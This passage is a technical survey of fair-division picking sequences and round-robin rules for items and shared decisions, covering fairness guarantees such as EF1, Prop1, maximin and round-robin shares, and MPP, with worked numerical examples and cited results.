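Celine and colleagues compare the worst cases of sequences using the egalitarian price, the largest possible ratio of the egalitarian welfare under the best alternative sequence to that under the sequence itself. The alternatives must keep the same order in the first cycle, because otherwise the price would always be infinite. For example, suppose that Ann picks before Bo and likes a clock best, and that the clock is the only item Bo wants. Bo gets nothing, whatever happens in later cycles, but both could have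 got something if he had picked first.

With at least as many items as agents, every recursively balanced sequence then has the same price:

- Compared with all picking sequences that share its first cycle, the price is the smaller of T − n + 1 and n.
- Compared with only the recursively balanced ones among them, it is the smaller of T/n rounded up and ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

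For three agents and seven items, the two prices are 3 and 2. The price of 3 arises when the agent who picks last in the second cycle values only her first pick and two other items, all equally. The other agents may take those two items before her second turn. A sequence that gave her the fourth and fifth turns would triple her utility.

The second price stays low even for large groups, and is at most 10 with 1,000 agents. Changing the order within later cycles can therefore help in a particular case, but it does not improve the worst case by this measure.

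#### The maximin share

The maximin share does separate the sequences. In most of them, the weakest guarantee belongs to the agent who picks last in the first cycle. Let t₂, t₃, … be the positions in the whole sequence of her second, third and later turns, and add T + 1 at the end of this list. Celine and colleagues prove that every agent gets at least α times her maximin share, where α is the smallest of

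1/(t₂ − n), 2/(t₃ − n), 3/(t₄ − n), …

They also show that no larger fraction is possible for the last agent. The exceptions are a few sequences with n + 2 to 2n − 1 items, where the second-to-last agent has the weakest guarantee.

In round-robin, the last agent's second turn is number 2n, so the first fraction is 1/n, and no other fraction is smaller. Round-robin therefore guarantees only 1/n of the maximin share once there are at least 2n − 1 items, and no recursively balanced sequence guarantees less. In balanced alternation, the last agent's second turn is number n + 1, but her third is number 3n. The second fraction is therefore 2/(3n − n) = 1/n, so balanced alternation is no better than round-robin once there are at least 3n − 1 items.

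Reversing the order once, after the first cycle, and keeping it reversed gives the best guarantee. The agent who picked last in the first cycle then picks first in every later one. Her guarantee is still the weakest, because picking first in the later cycles does not fully make up for picking last in the first.

An example with seven items and three agents shows the difference. Suppose agent 1 wants only g1, agent 2 wants only g2, and an agent who wants none of the remaining items takes the earliest one. Agent 3 values g1 and g2 at 7 each, but both are taken before her first turn. The table shows her utility under three sets of values for the other items, with the fraction of her maximin share in brackets.

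| Agent 3's values for g1 to g7 | Her maximin share | Round-robin: 1,2,3, 1,2,3, 1 | Balanced alternation: 1,2,3, 3,2,1, 1 | Reversed once: 1,2,3, 3,2,1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 (1/3) | 2 (2/3) | 2 (2/3) |
| 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 (1/2) | 2 (1/2) | 2 (1/2) |
| 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 (2/5) | 2 (2/5) | 3 (3/5) |
| **Guarantee for all valuations** | | **1/3** | **2/5** | **1/2** |

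In each row, agent 3's best division puts g1 in one part, g2 in another and everything else in the third. Her maximin share is therefore the total value of the five items that remain when she first picks. To reach it, she would need every valuable item among those five, but the other agents take some of these items even though they do not want them.

There are 18 recursively balanced sequences for three agents and seven items that start 1, 2, 3. Four of them guarantee 1/2, six guarantee only 1/3, and the other eight, including balanced alternation, fall in between.

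The advantage of the best picking sequences over round-robin shrinks as the number of items grows. With three agents and 30 items, the best sequence guarantees each agent 5/14 (about 0.36) of their maximin share, and round-robin guarantees 1/3. Both are far below 7/9, the fraction that some division can always give every agent. Balanced alternation needs a separate analysis under Borda scores, because they rule out lopsided valuations.

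Agents who pick earlier in the first cycle have much stronger guarantees. In the full version of their paper, Celine and colleagues show that with n agents and at least n items, under any recursively balanced sequence, the agent who picks i-th in the first cycle gets at least (n + 1 − i)/(2n − i) of her maximin share. With ten agents, this is 1/2 for the second agent, 2/11 for the ninth and 1/10 for the tenth.

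### Drawing the order by lot

A lottery gives every agent the same chance of each place in the picking order, and an expected utility of at least her proportional share. An agent can still envy another in expectation, as Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*. They start with the simplest case, in which each agent picks only one item.

Suppose that Ann, Bo and Cy divide an armchair, a bookcase and a clock, with these values.

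| | Armchair | Bookcase | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bo | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Cy | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Across the six possible orders, Ann gets the armchair three times, the bookcase once and the clock twice, for an average value to her of 39/6 = 6.5. Bo gets the bookcase five times and the clock once. Ann values Bo's items at 45/6 = 7.5 on average, so she envies him before the draw. She competes with Cy for the armchair, while Bo usually has no competition for the bookcase. Ann would still be wrong to copy Bo's choices, because she would then compete with him.

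Connor and colleagues measure this envy by the ratio between an agent's expected value for another agent's bundle and her expected value for her own. This ratio is at most 2 when each agent picks once. To see why, we can pair each order in which Ann picks before Bo with the order in which they swap places. When Ann picks first, she values her own item at least as much as Bo's. When Bo picks first, he chooses from the same items Ann had in the paired order, so she values his item no more than the one she picked there. Bo's two items together are therefore worth at most twice as much to Ann as the item she gets when she picks before him. The exact worst-case ratio is √2, or about 1.41.

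With more items and additive valuations, the worst-case ratio depends on whether the agents draw a new order for each cycle. If they do, it remains exactly √2. If they draw once and keep that order, as in round-robin, it is somewhere between 3/2 and 1 + 1/√2 (about 1.71).

The lower limit of 3/2 comes from an example with two cycles. Ann and Bo divide items with many other agents, and the two of them value only g1, g2 and g3, at about 1 each. Both like g1 best, but Ann's second choice is g2 and Bo's is g3. The other agents take items of their own in the first cycle and want g2 in the second.

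If Bo picks before Ann, he takes g1 and she takes g2. He then takes g3 in the second cycle, which leaves nothing of value for her. If Ann picks before Bo, she takes g1 and he takes g3, and another agent almost certainly takes g2 before her second turn. Ann's bundle is therefore worth about 1 to her in either case. She values Bo's bundle at about 2 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, which averages 1.5.

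Drawing a new order for each cycle improves the guarantee before the draw without weakening the one after it, since the resulting sequence is always recursively balanced and therefore EF1. The worst-case ratio for a single draw also depends on whether valuations are additive. Connor and colleagues put it between 2.25 and about 2.71 for submodular valuations. For the wider class of subadditive valuations, where two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, the ratio equals the number of cycles.

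### Envy of another place in the order

An agent may accept her bundle when she compares it with the others and still resent the order. Mahara, Mizutani and colleagues (2024), in *Position Fair Mechanisms Allocating Indivisible Goods*, compare what an agent gets under one order with what she would have got under another. A procedure is position envy-free up to one good if no agent prefers the bundle she would have got under another order once some single item is removed from it.

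Round-robin meets this standard with two or three agents, but fails with four or more whenever there are more items than agents. The following example has four agents and five items, and follows the pattern that Mahara and colleagues use.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Bo | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Cy | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Di | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

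If the agents pick in the order Ann, Bo, Cy, Di, they take g1, g2, g3 and g4 respectively. Ann then takes g5, which brings her total value to 19. In the reverse order, Di takes g2 and Cy takes g1. Bo's favourite, g2, is gone, so he takes g5, and Ann gets g4, which is worth 1 to her. The bundle she gets when she picks first would still be worth 9 to her without g1.

Ann loses twice because the new order also changes what the others pick. Cy takes Ann's favourite, and Di's pick leads Bo to take Ann's second choice. In larger groups, these knock-on effects can make an agent lose more items. Mahara and colleagues prove that, with n agents and enough cycles, the number of items to remove can be at least log₂ n, rounded down, which is nine for 1,000 agents.

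They also design a procedure that satisfies both EF1 and position envy-freeness up to one good for any number of agents. In each cycle, a computer matches every agent with one item to satisfy the group's rankings as well as possible, giving priority to high-ranked choices. The order of the agents then does not affect which set of items the group receives in a cycle. However, this procedure is more complicated than letting agents choose for themselves.

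### Efficiency

Round-robin can leave two agents with bundles that they would both like to change. Suppose Ann and Bo divide four items, with Ann picking first.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Bo | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Ann and Bo rank the items in the same order, so Ann gets g1 and g3, worth 10 to her, and Bo gets g2 and g4, worth 4 to him. If Ann trades g1 for both of Bo's items, each of their utilities rises to 12, so the round-robin allocation is not Pareto optimal.

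A one-for-one swap could never benefit both Ann and Bo. If Ann prefers Bo's item to her own, he must have taken it before she took hers. Her item was then still available to him, so he cannot prefer it to the one he took. Gains like those in the table depend on how strongly the agents prefer one item to another, which a ranking does not show. Round-robin misses these trades because an agent on her turn only chooses her best remaining item, which is also why the proof of EF1 needs only rankings.

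Bei and colleagues measure the loss by the sum of the agents' utilities. They scale each agent's valuation so that all the items together are worth 1 to her, since otherwise one agent's larger numbers could dominate the total. The price of round-robin is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total to the total under round-robin.

If the group can choose the best order of agents for each instance, the worst-case ratio of the optimal total value to round-robin's total value is exactly n. No division has a total above n, because no agent can get more than 1. Under a random order, each agent's expected value is at least 1/n, so the expected total is at least 1, and some order must achieve at least that.

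An example with 100 items and two agents comes close to this limit. Ann values the first ten items at 1/10 each and the others at 0, while Bo values all 100 at 1/100 each. If both break ties by taking the earliest item, Ann gets five of the ten she wants, and Bo gets half of all the items. Each has a utility of 1/2, for a total of 1. Giving Ann her ten items and Bo the other 90 would raise the total to 1.9.

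For larger groups, the corresponding example requires a number of items that grows exponentially with n. The loss is smaller with fewer items. Bei and colleagues show that the price is at most a constant times √n · log(nT). Reordering the agents in every cycle would not help in the exponential example, because the loss comes from the rule that each agent picks exactly once per cycle, however many items she wants.

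An unlucky order can be much worse, reducing the total to 1/n. The total cannot fall further because the first agent always gets at least 1/n. Suppose that the first agent values a very large number of items equally and each of the others wants only one item. The agent just ahead of her, indifferent among the remaining items, happens to take it. The first agent then ends with 1/n and everybody else with nothing, although another division would bring the total close to n. The price for the worst order is therefore n², or 4 for two agents.

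Bei and colleagues report later work showing that some EF1 division always comes within a factor of order √n of the highest total, so EF1 does not require losses this large. But EF1 also allows larger losses. If each agent wants only one item and gets the one another agent wants, the division is EF1 and the total is 0. Round-robin never gives a total of 0, because the agent who picks first always takes an item she wants.

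## Making shared decisions when all are known in advance

In item allocation, Prop1 follows from EF1. Envy does not apply to shared decisions, so Prop1 needs a different proof there. Conitzer and colleagues prove that offline round-robin satisfies Prop1 and gives every agent at least her round-robin share (RRS), whatever the order of turns, as long as valuations are additive and nonnegative.

### Why every agent gets her round-robin share

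The argument is the same as for items. For an agent Ann, let b(1) ≥ b(2) ≥ … ≥ b(T) be her best-case values for the T decisions in ranked order, with ties broken the way she would break them. Even if she is last in the order, at least one of her top kn decisions is still open on her k-th turn, so her k-th claim is worth at least b(kn) to her. Her first p claims therefore add up to at least her round-robin share. The other agents' turns cannot reduce this total, because no option has a negative value, and they may add a great deal to it if Ann likes their choices.

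### Why one change is enough for a proportional share

Ann wins a decision if the group chooses her favourite option in it, no matter who settled it. Her first k claims are all among her top kn decisions, so she wins at least k of her top kn decisions for every k up to p.

1. Go down Ann's ranking until the first decision that she has not won, and let ℓ be the number of decisions above it. If there is no such decision, she already has everything she wants.
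2. Change decision ℓ + 1 to her favourite option. She now has the full value of her top ℓ + 1 decisions.
3. If ℓ is at least p, she has at least her top p + 1 decisions. All T decisions fit into n groups of at most p + 1, and no group is worth more to her than her top p + 1. She therefore has at least one n-th of the total, which is her proportional share.
4. If ℓ is less than p, rank the decisions she had won before the change. The k-th of them is worth at least b(kn), and the first ℓ are simply her top ℓ. After the change, her utility is therefore at least

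b(1) + … + b(ℓ + 1) + b((ℓ + 1)n) + b((ℓ + 2)n) + … + b(pn).

5. The first ℓ + 1 terms add up to at least one n-th of her top (ℓ + 1)n values. Each later term b(kn) is at least one n-th of the n values that come after it in her ranking. Together, the terms cover the whole list, so the sum is at least her proportional share.

For example, suppose Ann and Bo face six decisions whose best outcomes are worth 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 to Ann, so her proportional share is 34/2 = 17. Bo goes first and claims the decision worth 8 to Ann. Ann claims the one worth 9, and from then on Bo claims whichever remaining decision Ann values most. Ann gets the decisions worth 9, 5 and 2. If she gets nothing from Bo's decisions, her total is 16, which is 1 short of her share. Here ℓ is 1, and changing the decision worth 8 to her preferred outcome would raise her total to 24.

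*Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) proves that round-robin still satisfies Prop1 when valuations are submodular but not necessarily additive, although it can violate EF1.

### Claiming the decision with the most at stake

In round-robin, an agent claims the decision with the highest best-case value, which may not be the one where choosing makes the most difference to her. Suppose Ann and Bo plan four dinners and four films, each with two options, and they prefer opposite options in each. Ann values each dinner at 10 if she gets her preferred option and 9 if she doesn't, and each film at 8 or 0. Bo values each film at 8 or 0 and each dinner at 1 or 0.

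Ann claims all four dinners, gaining only 1 from each turn, and Bo claims all four films. Ann ends with 40, which is above her proportional share of 36, but she would have had 36 even if Bo had decided everything.

Aziz and colleagues propose Max-Min Round Robin, in which each agent, on her turn, claims the open decision with the largest gap between her best and worst options. Ann and Bo then each claim two films, followed by two dinners, and Ann ends with 54. This equals her general fair share, which is the value of her worst options plus 1/n of the gap. Under ordinary round-robin, she would reach only 48 even if one film were changed in her favour.

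The variant always gives each agent her general fair share up to one change. In each decision, subtracting the value of an agent's worst option from the values of all her options leaves her favourite the same and makes her worst option worth 0. The Prop1 proof therefore applies to the resulting gaps.

It also applies when some of the original values are negative, in which case Prop1 itself can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose two people share three chores, and each chore gives whoever does it a utility of −100. One of them must do at least two. Even if she does only two, her utility is −200, and changing one decision in her favor raises it only to −100. This is below her proportional share, which is 0 because her best case is to do none, but above her general fair share of −150.

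### Compromises that nobody picks

Round-robin only ever selects an option that is some agent's favourite. Conitzer and colleagues show the cost with two agents and two decisions:

| | Ann's value | Bo's value |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1, extreme option | 1 | 0 |
| Decision 1, compromise | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Decision 2, extreme option | 0 | 1 |
| Decision 2, compromise | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ann claims decision 1 and Bo claims decision 2 regardless of who goes first, and each picks the extreme option. Both end with 1, but they would each have had 4/3 if they had chosen the compromise on both decisions.

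This loss does not violate any of the fairness standards. Each agent's proportional share is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6, so the round-robin outcome is fully proportional.

The loss can be much greater in larger groups. Suppose ten agents face ten decisions. Each decision has one extreme option per agent, worth 1 to her and 0 to the rest, and a compromise worth 0.99 to everyone. Taking turns gives each agent exactly her proportional share of 1, while always choosing the compromise would give each agent 9.9.

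### Leximin and maximum Nash welfare

Two well-known rules avoid such losses by comparing whole outcomes instead of letting agents choose one decision at a time. Leximin makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Maximum Nash welfare chooses the outcome with the highest product of utilities. Both rules are Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one agent and hurt nobody would improve the outcome by either measure. In the example, both choose the two compromises.

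Leximin compares agents' utilities with one another, so it needs a common scale. Conitzer and colleagues divide each agent's utility by her round-robin share (RRS), with a small adjustment for agents whose share is 0. Round-robin produces an outcome in which every agent's scaled utility is at least 1. Leximin makes the lowest scaled utility as high as possible, so it also gives every agent at least her RRS. RRS implies half of Prop1, so this version of leximin satisfies that too.

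Maximum Nash welfare needs no common scale, because doubling all of one agent's values doubles the product for every outcome. It satisfies Prop1 in full. Suppose instead that the outcome with the highest product fails Prop1 for Ann. Rescale the valuations so that her proportional share is 1 and every other agent's utility is 1, and let u be Ann's utility, which is below 1. If the group changed every decision to Ann's favourite, she would gain n − u, while the others could lose at most their combined utility of n − 1. Since n − u is larger than n − 1, changing at least one of these decisions would raise Ann's utility by more than it lowers the others' combined utility.

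Let δ be the others' total loss from changing that one decision. The product of their utilities was 1 and is now at least 1 − δ. Ann's utility has risen above u + δ but is still below 1, because Prop1 fails for her. The new product is therefore greater than

(1 − δ)(u + δ) = u + δ(1 − u − δ) ≥ u.

The old product was u, so the outcome did not have the highest product. This proof assumes that all agents can have positive utility at once. If they can't, the rule first gives positive utility to as many agents as possible, and the result still holds.

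Maximum Nash welfare gives a weaker guarantee on the round-robin share (RRS). For items, it guarantees each agent n/(2n − 1) of their RRS, because it satisfies EF1. Suppose Ann values four items at 9, 9, 5 and 5, and Bo values them at 10, 10, 0 and 0. Giving Bo the first two items and Ann the last two yields a product of utilities of 10 × 20 = 200. Giving each of them one of the first two, and Ann the last two, yields 19 × 10 = 190. Maximum Nash welfare therefore gives Ann 10, although her RRS is 14.

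For shared decisions, the guarantee falls to 1/n, and Conitzer and colleagues construct cases that come within a factor of about log n of this. The guarantee is weak because many small losses multiply in the product of utilities. With 100 agents, their construction includes a decision that adds about 3% to the utility of each of the other 99. Deciding it in Ann's favor would hurt each of them only slightly but would divide the product of their utilities by about 20, so the rule leaves her with about 5% of her round-robin share.

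### Max-Possible-Prop

Kahana and Hazon point out another failure, which affects maximum Nash welfare as well as round-robin. Their first example has one decision, two agents and six options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bo | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each agent's proportional share is 2.5, and only option 3 gives both of them that much. Round-robin selects option 1 if Ann goes first, for utilities of 5 and 2, and option 6 if Bo goes first, for utilities of 0 and 5. Maximum Nash welfare selects option 1, because the product of its utilities is 10 and no other option's product exceeds 9. RRS and Prop1 rule out no option. Every option satisfies RRS because there are fewer decisions than agents, which makes every round-robin share 0, and every option satisfies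 Prop1 because changing the only decision can give either agent her favourite.

Leximin scaled by RRS can also fail to choose a proportional outcome when one exists. In Kahana and Hazon's second example, the first decision has three options, worth 5,000, 2,500 and 50 to Ann and 30, 40 and 50 to Bo. In the second decision, one option is worth 1 to both, and the others are worth nothing. With two agents and two decisions, the round-robin share counts only the less valuable decision, so it is 1 for each agent and scaling by it changes nothing. Leximin therefore picks the third option in the first decision, which gives both agents 51. The proportional shares are 2,500.5 for Ann and 25.5 for Bo, so Ann gets about 2% of hers. The middle option would have given both agents at least their proportional shares, with 2,501 for Ann and 41 for Bo.

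Kahana and Hazon therefore propose a standard that depends on which outcomes are possible. An outcome satisfies α-Prop if every agent gets at least α times her proportional share, where α is above 0 and at most 1. An outcome satisfies Max-Possible-Prop (MPP) if it satisfies α-Prop for every α for which some outcome does. If a proportional outcome exists, an MPP outcome must be proportional. If the best possible outcome guarantees every agent only 60% of her proportional share, an MPP outcome must also give every agent at least 60%.

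Leximin meets this standard if each agent's utility is divided by her proportional share instead of her RRS. Leximin then maximizes the lowest scaled utility, which is the fraction of a proportional share that every agent gets at least.

With two agents, this version of leximin also satisfies RRS. In round-robin, the first agent always gets at least her proportional share, because each of her turns is worth at least the average of the n best-case values from that point in her ranking. The second agent gets at least her RRS. Let rᵢ be agent i's RRS divided by her proportional share, which is at most 1. If agent 1 goes first, both agents' scaled utilities are at least r₂, and if agent 2 goes first, both are at least r₁. Leximin maximizes the lowest scaled utility, so both agents' scaled utilities are at least the larger of r₁ and r₂. Each agent therefore gets at least her RRS, and half of Prop1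 follows.

### The conflict with three or more agents

With three or more agents, Kahana and Hazon prove that no rule can satisfy MPP and also guarantee a constant fraction of RRS, or of Prop1. The conflict arises even when three people divide items. This example follows the pattern of their proof:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 199 | 199 | 199 | 199 | 199 | 5 | 1,000 |
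| Bo | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cy | 995 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Everybody's proportional share is 333⅓. Bo values only g1. Without g1, Cy can get a value of at most 5, and only by taking g2, g3, g4 and g5. That leaves Ann with g6, which she values at 5. Every other division leaves somebody with less than 5, so MPP permits only this one.

Ann's RRS is 199 + 5 = 204, and she gets about 2.5% of it. One more item would bring her total to 204, which is 61% of her proportional share, so the outcome fails Prop1 as well.

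Both fractions can be as small as we like. If the four small values in Cy's row and Ann's value for g6 shrink together, Ann's utility shrinks with them while her RRS stays close to 200. For Prop1, the group needs more items like g3, so that each is a smaller part of Ann's total. With 301 items, one extra item would bring her to only about 1% of her proportional share. To extend the proof to larger groups, Kahana and Hazon add agents who like every option equally and so are satisfied with any outcome.

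### Which standard to prefer

The four rules divide the six items very differently. For round-robin, the table uses the order Bo, Ann, Cy.

| Rule | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 398 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Leximin scaled by RRS | 602 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 403 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Leximin scaled by proportional shares | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |

The first three outcomes satisfy both RRS and Prop1, but Cy could reasonably object to all of them because he loses the one item he cares about and gets almost nothing in return. Kahana and Hazon criticise RRS and Prop1 for allowing this. They argue that MPP is the better relaxation of proportionality because it takes every agent's value for every decision into account.

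Ann has a strong objection to MPP because, compared with round-robin, she loses 393 of a possible 1,000 so that Cy can gain 4 of a possible 1,000. MPP depends only on the agent with the smallest fraction of her proportional share, and it places no limit on what others must give up for a tiny improvement in that fraction. Maximum Nash welfare limits such sacrifices because it compares proportional gains and losses. Raising Cy from 3 to 4 would increase his utility by a third but cut Ann's roughly in half.

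MPP can also guarantee nothing to anyone. Suppose a clock and 30 books are to be divided among Ann and Bo, who both want only the clock, and Cy, who wants only the books. Either Ann or Bo must get nothing they want, so no positive fraction is possible for everybody, and every outcome satisfies MPP, including one that gives Cy no books. RRS still guarantees him ten. Leximin would give him all 30, because once the worst-off agent's utility can't be raised, it maximizes the utility of the next worst-off, and so on.

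An agent can also work out her RRS from her own valuation and compare it with what she receives. To check MPP, she would need everybody's valuations and a way to search all the outcomes. For a group that can do this, the case for MPP is strongest when a proportional outcome exists, as in the example with six options, because any other kind of outcome needlessly gives somebody less than their proportional share. When no outcome is close to proportional, as with Ann, Bo and Cy, RRS and Prop1 give more sensible results.

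### The rules compared

The next table shows what each rule guarantees when valuations are additive and otherwise unrestricted.

| Rule | Pareto optimal | Prop1 | RRS | MPP | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fast |
| Leximin scaled by RRS | Yes | At least half | Yes | No | NP-hard |
| Leximin scaled by proportional shares, two agents | Yes | At least half | Yes | Yes | NP-hard |
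| Leximin scaled by proportional shares, three or more agents | Yes | No constant fraction | No constant fraction | Yes | NP-hard |
| Maximum Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | At least 1/n | No | NP-hard |

Round-robin is the only one of these rules that people can carry out without a computer. For shared decisions, this advantage is hard to keep. A Pareto optimal outcome is easy to find, since the group can choose the option with the highest total value in each decision. But Conitzer and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find one that also satisfies RRS, or even the much weaker pessimistic proportional share (PPS).

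The proof again uses compromises. There are as many decisions as agents, and each decision has extreme options worth slightly less than 1 to a single agent and compromises worth 1/3 to each of three agents. If some series of compromises includes every agent exactly three times, it gives each agent exactly 1, and every outcome that satisfies both standards must do the same. Finding an outcome that satisfies both standards therefore solves an NP-hard covering problem.

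For allocating items, Conitzer and colleagues give a fast method that satisfies PPS and Pareto optimality. It maximises a weighted sum of utilities and adjusts the weights until everybody has at least p items. The method cannot always achieve RRS. Suppose Ann values four items at 4, 4, 1 and 1, and Bo values them at 3, 3, 2 and 2. Both have an RRS of 5, which they can reach if each takes one of the first two items and one of the last two. No choice of weights produces that division, because any weights that allow the first two items to be split give Bo both of the others.

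When all values are 0 or 1, maximum Nash welfare is easy to compute for allocations of items. Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar (2021) prove in *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* that computing it for shared decisions is NP-hard even with these values.

### Can Pareto optimality, RRS and Prop1 always hold together?

No rule in the table guarantees all three. Conitzer and colleagues asked in 2017 whether an outcome satisfying all three always exists, and nobody appears to have published a general answer by December 2026.

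The round-robin outcome satisfies RRS and Prop1. If we keep making changes that help someone and hurt nobody until no such change remains, the outcome still satisfies RRS because no agent's utility falls. It may no longer satisfy Prop1, which also depends on which decisions an agent has won, as the following seven items show.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | g7 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
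| Ann | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Bo | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 34 |

If Bo goes first, Ann gets g2, g4 and g6, worth 5 to her, and Bo gets the rest, worth 20 to him. Adding g1 would bring Ann to 10, above her proportional share of 7.5, so Prop1 holds. If Ann then trades all three of her items for g1, her value stays at 5 and Bo's rises to 28. This trade hurts neither of them, and no further trade could help one without hurting the other. But the best item Ann could add is now worth only 2 to her, which would bring her to 7, so Prop1 fails.

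If Ann instead gives up only g4 and g6 for g1, she has 7 and Bo has 23, which satisfies all three standards. The open question is whether such an outcome exists in every case.

An allocation that satisfies RRS, Prop1 and Pareto optimality exists in several special cases. With at most 4n − 2 items, RRS implies Prop1, so leximin scaled by RRS satisfies all three. Two agents dividing any number of items can start from a division that gives both their maximin shares and improve it until it is Pareto optimal. Both keep their maximin shares, which imply RRS and, as Garg and Sharma showed, Prop1.

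For shared decisions, all three properties can also be achieved together if every option is worth 0 or 1. Suppose Ann likes at least one option in k of the decisions. Her proportional share is k/n, and her RRS is k/n rounded down. If she gets her RRS but not her proportional share, changing one decision would gain her 1 and take her past k/n. RRS therefore implies Prop1, and leximin scaled by RRS again satisfies all three. For the same kind of preferences, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) shows that a voting rule called Proportional Approval Voting combines Pareto optimality with strong proportionality guarantees, although this rule is also NP-hard to compute. Kahana and Hazon give another positive result for Borda valuations of each decision.

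Garg and colleagues prove that RRS implies Prop1 in a neighbouring model, where a group chooses k goods from a longer list and everybody can enjoy all of them, as when a library buys books. Leximin therefore satisfies all three standards in that model. An agent who picks last does not lose her favourite book when somebody else picks it, so her RRS is the value of her best k/n books, rounded down to a whole number of books. This is always more than half of her proportional share. The proof does not carry over to shared decisions, where another agent can settle Ann's most important decision against her and her RRS may be a tiny fraction of her proportional share.

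## Turn order fixed to arriving items or decisions

The offline guarantees depend on each agent being able to claim, on her turn, the remaining decision she values most. In online round-robin, the number of turns each agent gets still differs by at most one, but an agent can't save a turn for a decision that matters more to her.

The EF1 proof fails online for the same reason. It relies on Ann being able to take Bo's next item instead of her own, but g2 has not arrived when Ann gets g1, and when it does arrive, it goes to Bo.

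In the six-item example, Ann goes first and ends with a value of 0, which violates EF1, Prop1 and RRS. Longer sequences make the failure worse. With 100 items in the same pattern, her proportional share and her round-robin share are both 250, but her bundle is still worth 0, and one more item would raise it only to 10. Ending her envy would require removing all 50 valuable items from Bo's bundle.

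Going first guarantees an agent her proportional share offline, but online the only advantage of an early place is an extra turn when T is not a multiple of n.

### What the number of turns guarantees

Online round-robin still guarantees the pessimistic proportional share (PPS). Whatever the arrival order, each agent chooses her favourite option in at least p decisions, and her favourite options in any p decisions are together worth at least her PPS. An agent with an extra turn is guaranteed at least the sum of her p + 1 lowest best-case values.

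No higher guarantee is possible for an agent with p turns. In the example, Bo gets exactly his PPS of 3 when he goes first. Any agent dividing items can also get exactly her PPS, if the p items she values least arrive on her turns.

This guarantee is often worth nothing, because an agent's PPS is 0 whenever she does not care about at least p of the decisions. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with two agents and eight decisions. One agent cares about four of the decisions and values her favourite option in each at 1, so her proportional share is 2, but her PPS is 0. In larger groups, the PPS can be 0 even if an agent is indifferent to a smaller fraction of the decisions. With ten agents and 100 decisions, an agent who cares about 90 of them can have a PPS of 0, and she may get nothing if the other ten fall on her turns.

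The number of turns also guarantees a fraction of Prop1. The other agents settle at most T − p decisions. Let u be an agent's utility, and let g be the most she could gain by changing one of those decisions to her favourite option. Changing all of them would give her everything she wants, which is worth n times her proportional share. Therefore

u + (T − p)g ≥ n · Propᵢ, and so u + g ≥ n/(T − p) · Propᵢ.

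With two agents and four decisions, the fraction n/(T − p) is 1, so Prop1 holds in full. With six decisions it is 2/3, the same fraction Ann has in the example (10 out of 15). With 100 decisions it is 4%.

### When the stakes are similar

The arrival order can hurt an agent less if her best-case values do not vary much. Suppose they are all positive and the highest is at most r times the lowest, b. Her p turns are then worth at least pb. Her round-robin share (RRS) is a sum of p values, each at most rb, so it is at most prb. She therefore gets at least 1/r of her RRS. For example, she gets at least half if no decision matters more than twice as much to her as any other. If all her best-case values are equal, as they are under Borda valuations of each decision, she gets her full RRS.

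The fraction 1/r is the best possible. Suppose two agents divide three items, which are worth r, 1 and r to Bo in order of arrival. If Bo is second, he gets only the middle item, worth 1. His RRS is his second-highest value, r.

Similar stakes do not ensure Prop1, because small disadvantages add up if they always affect the same agent. Suppose Ann values every item that arrives on her turn at 1 and every item that arrives on Bo's turn at 1.1. After k cycles, she has items worth k, and her proportional share is 1.05k. Adding one of Bo's items would give her only 1.1 more, so Prop1 fails from the 23rd cycle on. She still has at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of her RRS.

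### Random orders

If the agents draw the order by lot before anything arrives, each agent makes each decision with probability 1/n. Agent i's expected utility from decision t is then at least bᵢᵗ/n, so her expected total over all T decisions is at least her proportional share. With items, it is exactly her proportional share, because she gets nothing on the other agents' turns.

In the example, Ann and Bo each average 15 online, as they do offline. But depending on the toss, Ann gets either 0 or 30 online, compared with 10 or 20 offline.

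Drawing a new turn order for each cycle leaves the average result unchanged, because each decision still belongs to each agent with probability 1/n. It also makes extreme results less likely. In the example, each of the three cycles contains one item that Ann values, and she gets it if she has the second turn in that cycle.

| Cycles in which Ann is second | Ann's total | Bo's total | Probability with one draw | Probability with a draw per cycle |
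|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

With a new draw for each cycle, Ann and Bo have a 3/4 chance of ending with one of the two pairs of totals from the offline version. The standard deviation of Ann's total falls from 15 to about 8.7.

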